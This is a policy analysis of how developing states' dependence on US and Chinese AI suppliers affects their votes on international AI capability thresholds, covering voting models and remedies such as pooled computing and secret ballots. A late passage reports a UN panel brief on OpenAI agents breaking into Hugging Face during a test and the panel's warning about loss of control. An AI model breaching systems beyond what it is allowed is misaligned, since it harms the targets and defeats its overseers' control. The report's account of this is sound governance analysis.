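Most of these states probably have not decided what limits they would choose. Costa Rica's co-chair said that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. A government that has not decided what it wants from AI is unlikely to have decided how capable a model should be allowed to become.

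The evidence for Africa is more detailed. Segun and colleagues (2025) use the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 41 African countries for laws, government actions and work by outside groups on "safety, accuracy and reliability". It found evidence of at least one of these in 11 countries and of all three only in Kenya. Segun and colleagues add that no African country had an AI safety institute, and that African groups lack the computing power for complex tests of frontier models. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair of the scientific panel, told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries cannot yet test or audit these systems.

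Small foreign ministries face more basic problems. In preparatory talks in April 2026, the G77 asked the organisers to help developing countries take part, including by paying for travel.

Lack of staff only partly explains why governments discuss deepfakes and not catastrophe. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that disinformation, bias and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit laws that governments already know how to write. The dangers of more capable systems are more diffuse and uncertain, and even a government that recognised them might not know what to do.

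If this is the usual case, many states have no hidden threshold for a supplier to suppress. In a vote, they would have to form a view quickly, perhaps from what the supplier's officials told them about the risks. Costa Rica's co-chair made a related point when she said that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured. Chatham House also thinks the gap between the two leaders and everyone else limits other countries' access to AI and their ability to shape standards. Dependence could therefore matter before a state has any preference to hide. A version of premise 4 would then still hold, but it would be much harder to test.

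### Do heavily dependent states say less?

If dependence silences governments, lightly dependent states should say more about limits than heavily dependent ones. The published record does not allow a proper comparison. Burundi, the lightest user of the four states scored earlier, is missing from Iluobe and Selvan's sample and from Okolo and Raji's list of thirteen African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Other light users are likely to be missing too, because a country that hardly uses AI has little reason to write a strategy for it. No study found so far has rated India's documents on the same scale as the African ones.

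We can compare a handful of African states whose supplier ties came up earlier. The table shows Iluobe and Selvan's ratings, which cover safety in the broad sense.

| Country | Known supplier ties | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Has Africa's only AI cloud region | Medium | Medium-high |
| Kenya | American and Chinese operators | Medium-high | Medium-high |
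| Senegal | National data centre with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan | Low | Not rated |
| Zambia | Mostly Chinese-run data centres | Low | Low |
| Egypt | Alibaba's Qwen in a national project | Low | Not rated |
| Uganda | Alibaba's Qwen in a national project | Not rated | Low |

The four countries listed only with Chinese ties all score low, but this is weak evidence of Chinese influence because the list is not a sample and the table leaves out these countries' American suppliers. Ethiopia, a close partner of China, has a strategy that scores medium-high, although its speeches score low. It is also unclear why Beijing would discourage talk of safety when a group it helped set up asks for shared safety tests. Differences in capacity explain the scores at least as well, since Kenya and South Africa have some of Africa's most developed AI sectors and write more about the risks.

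Two of the speeches in Geneva fit the claim that suppliers constrain states' positions. El Salvador, which had recently joined Pax Silica, spoke against slowing progress, while Eswatini, a small country with a much smaller AI industry, asked for enforceable rules. But El Salvador also has a law to promote AI and a national agency to attract investment in it. Its government would very likely have given the same speech without Pax Silica, and its enthusiasm for AI may be the reason it joined.

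## If votes did follow suppliers, would thresholds stay where they are?

If developing states voted as their suppliers do, the threshold could stay where it is, loosen sharply or tighten, depending on where the United States and China stood, how many states followed each of them, and what voting rule applied. The model below illustrates this with invented positions. The real positions are hard to place on any scale because neither supplier has publicly named a level of AI capability at which it wants the world to stop.

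### What the US and China want

The US objects to international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that worries about AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". He added that dialogue in the Council and elsewhere must not drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would encourage AI and "not rein it in", as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. The September statements go further than the US complaint in February that the UN's scientific panel exceeded the organisation's mandate, because they reject global governance in any forum.

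But this objection is about who sets the limits, and it is little guide to which limits Washington would accept if it set them itself. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Kratsios wanted governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. The June directive on Anthropic's models also showed that the US government will restrict a model when it sees a reason to.

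China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. At the same September meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for developing countries to have a larger say. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also defended every state's right to choose its own AI products and attacked exclusive "small circles" that force states to pick sides. He was probably thinking of American coalitions such as Pax Silica. A second Xinhua report in Chinese says that in November he told the Council that safety and control should be a bottom line and that AI must always remain under human control, and called for helping the Global South catch up. The English version, Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), leaves out the passage on human control but keeps his complaint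 about "technological barriers".

CNews, a Russian technology site, sums up China's September position as a call for restrictions, which is stronger than the speech as Xinhua reported it. Regulation need not mean a capability limit, and none of the reports mentions a capability at which developers would have to stop. Fu also encouraged open-source AI, which a strict rule on releasing powerful models would curtail. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports this claim alongside Xi's own words, which were about keeping AI under human control.

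A state that copied Washington in a UN vote would presumably oppose any global threshold. A state that copied Beijing would support a UN process, but it could back a strict limit, a loose one or none.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have also started to talk to each other about AI. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text the "AI Dialogue", but both say that the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. China counted it as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

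The incident channel is the most concrete result, but the White House text does not specify which agencies will run it or which incidents will trigger it, as the Arabic news site Arab48 points out. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government as possible subjects.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This comes closest to the subject of thresholds, since nobody can enforce a capability limit without a test for it. But two governments can share their tests and still disagree about what result should stop a release.

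Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

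None of this appears to bind either country, and none of the published results limits how capable a model may become. They are an agreement to talk, an undefined channel, an understanding about military decisions that each side describes differently, and a promise of guardrails.

In December 2025 the US voted against a General Assembly text demanding human control over nuclear command. Eleven months later it was advertising the Shenzhen understanding, a deal with China on human control of military decisions. The US may therefore have objected partly to the UN as the forum for such agreements. The nuclear text also raised other disputes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

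### A model in which the middle voter decides

Suppose states vote on a single limit, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 10 (no limit). Each state has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. Anyone can propose a change, and a simple majority decides. All the numbers below are invented, including those for the US and China.

Nine founding states hold positions of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8. China is one of the states at 5, and the US is at 8. The limit ends up at 5, the position of the middle state, because the six states at 5 or above vote down a proposal of 4 and the six at 5 or below vote down a proposal of 6.

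Now ten developing states join, with free ideal points of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 7. There are nineteen states, so the middle one is the tenth, and it stands at 4. Here wider participation makes the limit stricter. What happens next depends on whom the new states copy:

| What the ten new states do | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| Vote freely | 4 |
| All abstain | 5 |
| Five copy the US and five copy China | 5 |
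| All copy China | 5 |
| All copy the US | 8 |

The claim that wider participation changes little holds in the middle three rows but not in the last, where the new states have a very large effect, opposite to the one they wanted.

In this example, two followers can undo the effect of wider participation. In the free vote, eleven of the nineteen states stand at 4 or lower. If two of the newcomers among them copied either supplier, only nine would be left, and the limit would go back to 5. It would not matter whether the two moved to 5 or to 8, because a majority vote counts how many states are on each side of a proposal, not how far away they are. Raising the limit beyond 5 takes many more followers. If all ten newcomers copy one supplier or the other, the limit stays at 5 until seven of them follow the US, when it moves to 6. It reaches 8 when nine follow the US.

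The limit returns to 5 so easily because China happens to hold the same position as the founders' middle voter. If China were at 2 instead, the nine founders on their own would still choose 5. But if all ten newcomers then copied China, its influence would tighten the limit to 2, from the 4 they would have chosen freely. China's statements neither establish nor rule out a position near 2.

Rivalry between the suppliers also matters, because it splits their followers. If the bilateral dialogue led the US and China to settle on 7, and all ten newcomers copied them, twelve of the nineteen states would be at 7, and so would the limit. Without the agreement, the same ten states, split evenly between the suppliers, would have left the limit at 5. A deal between Washington and Beijing could therefore work against a developing state that wants strict limits, although a strict deal would pull the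 followers toward stricter ones.

The most doubtful part of the model is the free positions, which assume that most developing states would like a stricter limit than the founders would. The strategies and speeches in the previous section give little support for that assumption. If the newcomers' ideal points were spread evenly around 5, the limit would stay at 5 even without supplier influence. So a threshold that doesn't move after more states join is poor evidence that suppliers are holding it in place.

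A single scale also leaves out bargaining over other subjects. A government at 3 might accept a limit of 6 in return for cheap computing power, and Fu has offered this mix of safety and help with catching up in speeches. Once states vote on limits and access together, there may be no middle position, because somebody can usually design an alternative to any package that a majority prefers. The outcome would then depend heavily on who drafts the text.

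### Two-thirds, consensus and weighted votes

Serious international limits are rarely set by simple majority. The Chinese-led organisation WAICO, for example, requires two-thirds of the votes when consensus fails. In the model, that would be thirteen of the nineteen votes.

Suppose the nine founders have already set the limit at 5 when the others join. The table shows how the limit then changes under each rule, in whole steps.

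| Rule | New states vote freely | Half copy each supplier | All copy the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Consensus | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the new states arrived too late to tighten the limit, even if they vote freely, because only eleven states prefer 4 to 5. The same rule protects the limit from the suppliers. If all ten newcomers copy the US, thirteen states prefer 6 to 5, but only eleven want to go any looser. A state that expects suppliers to strongly influence others might therefore prefer to require a large majority, provided it can accept the original limit.

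Under consensus, a single objector can block any change, so an existing limit of 5 would stay in place whatever the newcomers do. But no global threshold exists yet, so talks would start from 10, meaning no limit. The US, at 8, would accept a limit of 7, because 7 is one step from its ideal point and no limit is two. It would be indifferent between 6 and no limit, and would block anything stricter than 6. Ten more states cannot change this, whether they vote freely or copy Washington. If the US is at 10 on any limit set by the UN, as its September statements seem to suggest, consensus will not produce a limit.

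Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may test this. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards, and that the US objected at once. The G20 works by consensus, so the US could keep the British plan out of the final text even if it had the backing of all six members that are developing states in the sense used here (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa).

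Consensus does less harm where states already nearly agree. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Every government might stand at 0 or 1 on that question, including those that stand at 8 on model training. But such a ban limits only use and leaves open whether a developer may build a model that could help with such weapons.

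Other voting rules would give the suppliers more influence than one vote each. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* quotes a list by Posner and Sykes of ways voting rules differ, which includes weighted voting and "cameralism". If votes were weighted by computing power, the US would hold a clear majority, and the limit would be 8 however the other eighteen states voted. Under cameralism, groups of states with similar interests each have to approve a text separately. If the US and China formed one chamber and everybody else the other, the result would be much like consensus, because the US could block any limit of 6 or stricter in its own chamber.

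### When a supplier stays out

A state that dislikes a treaty can usually decline to join. If the US stayed out of the treaty in the model, the other eighteen states would choose a threshold of 4 in a free vote. American companies would still face only American rules. If the US kept its own threshold at 8, we could infer little about the world's most dangerous systems from the treaty's threshold.

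China might not accept a limit of 4 that bound Chinese companies and left American ones free, since it would give the Americans the lead, so China could well leave too. The remaining seventeen states would still vote for 4, but even a limit of 0 would not stop either country's frontier developers.

Being able to stay out therefore works much like a veto. If the US would join only a treaty looser than 6, the others have to choose between a limit of 4 without American companies and a limit of 7 with them. The states most worried about catastrophe might well choose 7, since it would restrict the companies that matter most. Their votes have some influence on this choice, but the US determines the options.

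An absent supplier can also influence the outcome through the states that follow it. If all ten newcomers copied the US, the treaty's limit would be 8 even though the US had no vote on it. Under consensus, a single follower could block the text.

WAICO is the opposite case, a body that China founded and the US has not joined. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but WAICO has set no threshold. Any threshold it did set might apply to companies in Hangzhou if members agreed to be bound, but would not apply to those in San Francisco.

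### What can a majority do without the suppliers?

Even if neither the US nor China joins a treaty, other states can try to establish a norm, bar non-compliant models from their markets, or set rules for data centres on their own soil. Each could have some effect on AI companies, but for most developing states the effect looks small.

Norms sometimes influence countries that reject the treaty behind them. The US never joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, but it largely stopped using them. It then sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and five European members of the convention gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has had less influence, as no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons since it was adopted. Governments that regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security seem more likely to respond to a threshold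 as nuclear-armed states have responded to the nuclear ban than as the US responded to the mine ban in peacetime.

A norm could also influence the companies directly. At the Security Council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and Amodei asked for ways to verify those measurements. If a majority of states adopted such standards, the companies could follow them even if Washington objected. The majority has an opening here because both men are asking for rules that their own government opposes. But a company that follows a standard voluntarily can drop it when a competitor gets ahead, and neither man offered to let a vote of 193 states decide when his company must stop.

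Market access has more force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts members' trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every UN member eventually joined. But the US was one of the treaty's early backers, so the example is weaker evidence of how to bring in a reluctant superpower. The European Union already imposes duties on large AI models sold there, and a developer has to comply, offer a different version or leave a rich market.

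Most developing states cannot make that threat alone, because they buy so little that an American developer could give up many of these markets and lose little. India is a partial exception, because its many users make it an attractive future market. A group of developing states that joined the EU's rules would add weight to them, but most of the pressure would still come from the EU.

Enforcing a market rule would also hurt the state that enforces it. Suppose Kenya voted for a threshold and an American model then crossed it. The vote itself would have done Kenya very little harm, but to apply the rule, Kenya would have to take the model away from its own banks and hospitals. A dependent state could therefore vote as it liked and still fail to enforce the rule, even if the supplier made no threats, and a study of votes would not detect this.

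A second weakness of market rules is that they apply only to sales. A company could train a model beyond the threshold, keep it out of the countries that ban it and use it in its own laboratory. Some catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a system during development, can arise even if the system is never sold.

Hosting rules could apply to training itself. A state can require tests, inspections or a ceiling on the size of training runs in any data centre on its territory, whoever owns it. The Gulf states, Malaysia, India and Brazil could in principle use such rules. But a company that disliked them could move the work to its home country, where most of the computing power already is. The host would then lose the investment and the training run would go ahead anyway. A ban works only if most plausible hosts adopt it together and the company can't train in the US instead, which an American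 company always can.

Washington may also reduce foreign hosts' bargaining power. On 20 November Trump said that the US would not allow its companies to build data centres outside the country, and KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for those that try. It is unclear whether this is policy, because his Commerce Department promotes exports of American cloud services, and its November chip rule favours American companies that run data centres in countries such as Indonesia. If the ban took effect, host governments would have fewer American data centres to attach conditions to, and local companies would still need American chips to build replacements.

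## What could loosen a supplier's hold on a state's position?

Several remedies would make a supplier's threats less likely or less damaging, but no published evidence found so far shows that any of them has changed a state's vote on AI limits. Most of the research is about supply and security, such as whether a hospital would keep its AI model after a cut-off, rather than what the foreign ministry would do with its greater freedom. The best example of developing states taking a position that neither supplier endorsed is a joint statement from September 2026, but they gave up little by signing it.

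Each remedy blocks only some of the ways a supplier can influence votes. A second supplier makes threats less frightening, but it doesn't stop local businesses from wanting the next model. None of the remedies would undo a treaty clause, and they are irrelevant to a state that agrees with its supplier without being pressured.

### Buying from both suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to have organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. The United States has itself adopted part of this approach in a June 2026 presidential memorandum, which tells its national-security agencies to draw on models from diverse suppliers.

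A second supplier reduces the damage that the first can do. In the decision rule's example of a binding limit, the government stood to gain 7 by opposing its supplier but expected to lose 15 (a 30 per cent chance of 50 in damage), so it gave way. If a second supplier could quickly take over most of the work and cut the damage to 15, the expected loss would fall to 4.5, less than the gain, and the government would vote as it liked.

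Buying from both a US and a Chinese supplier doesn't reduce a state's expected loss if both oppose its vote. Suppose the government buys half its AI from each, and each has a 30 per cent chance of retaliating and doing 25 in damage. The expected loss is (0.3 × 25) + (0.3 × 25) = 15, the same as with one supplier. Both could easily oppose a vote for a strict threshold, because it would bind frontier companies in both countries. Buying from both should help a state most on questions that divide Washington and Beijing, such as how large a role the UN should have.

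The best evidence that rivalry protects states comes from foreign aid. Carter and Stone found that the United States punished typical recipients less often during the last years of the Cold War than after it. Kenya has both American and Chinese AI suppliers, joined the Chinese-led WAICO and signed the September statement, which neither the United States nor China signed. But the United Arab Emirates, which depends on American chips, signed it too, so Kenya's mix of suppliers may not explain why it signed.

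Using two suppliers also requires two sets of contracts, tests and trained staff. American export packages exclude Chinese-controlled companies, so a state buying from both countries would have to run the two systems side by side.

### Can poorer states copy the swing states?

*Brokerage in the Black Box*, the January 2026 study, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning states with real technical capacity that deal with both powers but cannot impose rules on others. The three states use different methods.

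South Korea delays choosing between the United States and China because it would lose a lot by siding fully with either. It is a core American ally, and more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. The study also describes South Korea's top-tier status under the Biden-era chip rule as partial protection, but the United States never enforced that rule.

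Singapore cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects, such as cyber security or digital trade, without making broader commitments. Singapore is also hard to avoid because much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its undersea cables and data centres.

According to the study, India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and some of that language remained in later negotiations.

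All three have something that the suppliers want, and the study's definition leaves out most poorer states. South Korea's method would be the hardest to copy because it rests on a huge industry. The other two methods depend more on skilled diplomats than on factories, but small foreign ministries are short of diplomats who know AI. Some poorer states could have a different kind of leverage. Zambia, for example, mines a lot of copper, which data centres use heavily. The study accepts that control of a supply chain can make a country a swing state, but it does not examine any mineral exporter.

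The study, by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, also covers bargaining and the wording of agreements but not votes. Tran acknowledges that three cases are few and that the study leaves out Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE. It doesn't offer a full causal theory either. A study of states that tried to hedge and failed would be a useful check.

### Open-weight models on local machines

A supplier can't switch off a model that a state has already downloaded, but the state needs machines to run it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight Kimi K3. Their figures for a very large cluster imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million before power, buildings and staff. That is roughly half to three-quarters of the grant for the University of Cape Town's shared computing project. Woodward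 and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for sensitive government work and critical services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to national languages costs less than $10 million.

Egypt, Uganda and several other states already use foreign open-weight models in national projects, though not necessarily on their own machines. Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that SEA-LION handles Indonesian languages better than leading corporate models. No published work links any of these projects to a change in a state's position on AI limits.

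Access to Chinese open-weight models still depends on Beijing, which could restrict future releases, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Washington could also interfere. In July 2026, American start-ups and a group of companies that included Microsoft and Nvidia protested after reports that it was considering limits on access to these models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves and keep enough computing power to run them, because a download site can close as easily as an online service.

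### Pooled regional computing

Sharing a system lowers the cost to each state. If twenty states split a $100 million system equally, each would pay $5 million. The EU already shares supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme. Among developing states, the nearest example in Woodward and Rogoyski's article is a supercomputer established in India in 2026 with Emirati money and American chips. African Union members have named computing infrastructure a priority, but no large AI facility run jointly by African governments is known yet.

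A shared system can also concentrate the risk. If the United States refused one chip licence, every member would suffer at once. The host government could also cut off its partners, which would make it a new supplier with a hold over them.

The larger objection is that "sovereign" data centres usually run on imported chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's finding that about 70 per cent of government-backed AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Yew and colleagues compare the sale of "sovereign" AI with oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in formally independent states. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came for a resource the country already had, while AI companies are selling one. This makes the AI buyer's position weaker in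 one respect, because a government that nationalised an oil well still had the oil, but one that seized a data centre would still need foreign chips to replace the old ones.

Computing power also achieves little by itself. In Singh and Sengupta's planning model, a country's control over its models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A country that scores 0.8 on computing and 0.1 on data gets only 0.08. Singh and Sengupta assumed this relationship rather than measuring it, but it is a reasonable warning against buying machines before building data capacity.

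### Guarantees of access

A state could ask its supplier to promise not to cut off access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest copying the assurances that governments seek for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for broken promises.

Even a notice period could change a vote. Suppose six months' warning gave the government in the example time to move its work elsewhere, reducing the damage from a cut-off from 50 to 20. The expected loss would then be 0.3 × 20 = 6, less than the 7 it gains by opposing the supplier.

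No developing state appears to have an enforceable guarantee of this kind. The UAE's partnership with the United States is perhaps the closest, but the UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China in return. A guarantee with such conditions puts the supplier's previously vague hold in writing. South Korea's experience suggests that one administration can withdraw what another has granted.

Most poor states have little to offer in exchange, so they would probably do better to negotiate as a group. They could ask for a clause under which access does not depend on votes in international bodies. The clause would be hard to enforce, since a supplier that wanted to punish a vote could always cite security reasons.

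### Joint positions

Acting together also makes retaliation less likely for each state. If fifty states opposed a supplier that could punish only five of them, each state's risk of retaliation would fall from 30 to 3 per cent, and its expected loss from 15 to 1.5.

Developing states might loosen a supplier's hold by negotiating as a group, but neither the G77 nor the African Union has adopted a position on catastrophic thresholds. China, one of the two suppliers, helps draft the G77's statements, while neither supplier belongs to the African Union. Yew and colleagues describe the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda developed for the 108-country Forum of Small States. It encourages small states to pool demand and talent but does not set out a negotiating position.

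On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the head of the European Commission issued the closest thing to a joint position on thresholds, a statement on frontier AI. Five of the countries are developing states: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. In the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the group asks for mandatory testing before companies deploy models and for shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

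This goes further than the national strategies and Geneva speeches discussed earlier. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China did not join. Singapore and the UAE, both members of the American-led Pax Silica, backed the kind of body that Washington rejected at the Security Council two days later.

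The statement is still weak evidence about votes. It names no threshold, and its institution would hold a meeting when a model crossed one rather than stop the developer. More than 120 other G77 members have not signed, although it remains open to them. The signatories do not seem to have suffered for signing. The November chip rule covers Singapore, but it also covers four states that had not signed and leaves out Kenya and South Africa.

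A dispute over shipping shows that acting in large numbers doesn't always protect states. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has 176 members. In April 2025 it backed a plan to charge ships for emissions above a set level. President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted for the plan, without singling any out, and the formal vote in October 2025 never took place, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. On 4 December 2026 the agency postponed the decision again, to October 2027, as Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports.

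The pressure seems to have changed the outcome more than states' positions. At talks in September 2026, small and island states were still pushing for stricter rules. Observers thought at least two-thirds of members supported central pricing and rewards for early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot could loosen a supplier's hold, because a supplier can't reward or punish a vote that it can't see. The General Assembly already elects members of the Security Council this way, and governments use the secrecy to break promises. In 1996 Australia lost an election for a Council seat after receiving fewer votes than states had pledged to it. However, the Assembly doesn't decide resolutions by secret ballot, and no body is known to have held one on AI limits.

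The International Whaling Commission has argued about secret ballots for years. Japan, which many people accused of buying votes, repeatedly proposed them, arguing that small states faced boycotts and other pressure from anti-whaling campaigners. Opponents, who wanted the public to see how governments voted, narrowly defeated the proposal in 2006.

This drawback of secrecy also appears in the decision rule, because a government gets no credit for a stand that nobody can see. In the binding-limit example, secrecy would reduce the gain from opposing the supplier from 7 to 5, so the government would need the chance of retaliation to be below 10 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in an open vote. Secrecy should usually reduce the chance of retaliation by more than that difference. On a symbolic resolution, though, the gain would fall from 2.1 to 0.1, leaving the government almost no reason to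 take a stand.

A secret ballot would also protect only the vote, since governments would still negotiate, ratify and enforce the limit in public. It would not have saved the shipping plan either, because members never voted on it.

### Advice from the UN's scientific panel

A government that relies on its supplier's account of the risks needs another source of information. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building one at home, with independent testing and trained staff, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members the General Assembly appointed over American objections, offers its reports free to every government.

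The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has experts from all five UN regions. The central warning of its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In September 2026 the panel published a shorter brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

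Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's main argument that developers can often fix ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent, but that better planning can make its behaviour worse if it is pursuing the wrong goal, because it gets better at reaching that goal. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A Zambian ministry could use that definition in a negotiation without asking an American or Chinese official to explain the danger.

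There is no clear sign yet that the advice has changed anyone's position. The first report came out on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the G77's statement still mentioned neither catastrophic risk nor capability limits, though the group may have finished writing it before the report appeared. The September brief came out on the same day as the joint statement, and dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN Secretary-General welcomed both. But the signatories must have agreed the joint statement before they could read the brief, and it does not mention the panel. A better test will come in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report feeds into the second Global Dialogue in New York.

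The UN scientific panel is also less independent of the suppliers than its membership suggests, because it relies on AI companies and investigators they choose for much of what it knows about incidents inside their systems. It can't determine where a threshold should be. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments waiting for clear evidence may act too late.

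### Would freer states want stricter limits?

Developing states could split over AI as they did over shipping emissions, so each remedy could push them toward stricter or looser limits. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* lists Algeria, Iraq, Kuwait and Somalia, which it describes as oil producers, among a group of states that opposed the emissions plan as it stood. These four had their own reasons to want looser rules and would probably have opposed the plan without any American threats. Island states wanted stricter rules despite the threats.

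| Remedy | Why a state might want looser limits | Why it might want stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers | Wider use of AI gives more businesses a stake in new models | It can back a strict text that only one supplier opposes |
| Open-weight models | It needs developers to keep publishing their weights | It may see criminals using the same models |
| Pooled computing | It may want to train larger models itself | It can test foreign models for dangers |
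| Access guarantees | A ceiling could stop the new models it was promised | It has less to fear from supporting a ceiling |
| Joint positions | G77 texts put development first | The September statement asks for a body that responds to thresholds |
| Secret ballots | It can oppose limits without answering to its public | It can support limits without answering to its supplier |
| Scientific panel | It may decide that present harms matter more | The panel warns that safeguards are falling behind |

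The panel is the remedy most likely to lead states to favour stricter limits, because it is the only one that gives governments new reasons to worry about catastrophic risk. Open-weight models and pooled computing probably lead them to favour looser limits, since a state that has spent money on its own AI has more to lose from strict ones. A campaigner for strict thresholds might therefore pay for advice and testing before hardware, while a campaigner for developing states' independence might pay for hardware first and would have to accept whatever positions those states then took. India, which had more freedom than most at the G20 in 2023, used it to steer the discussion away from precaution.
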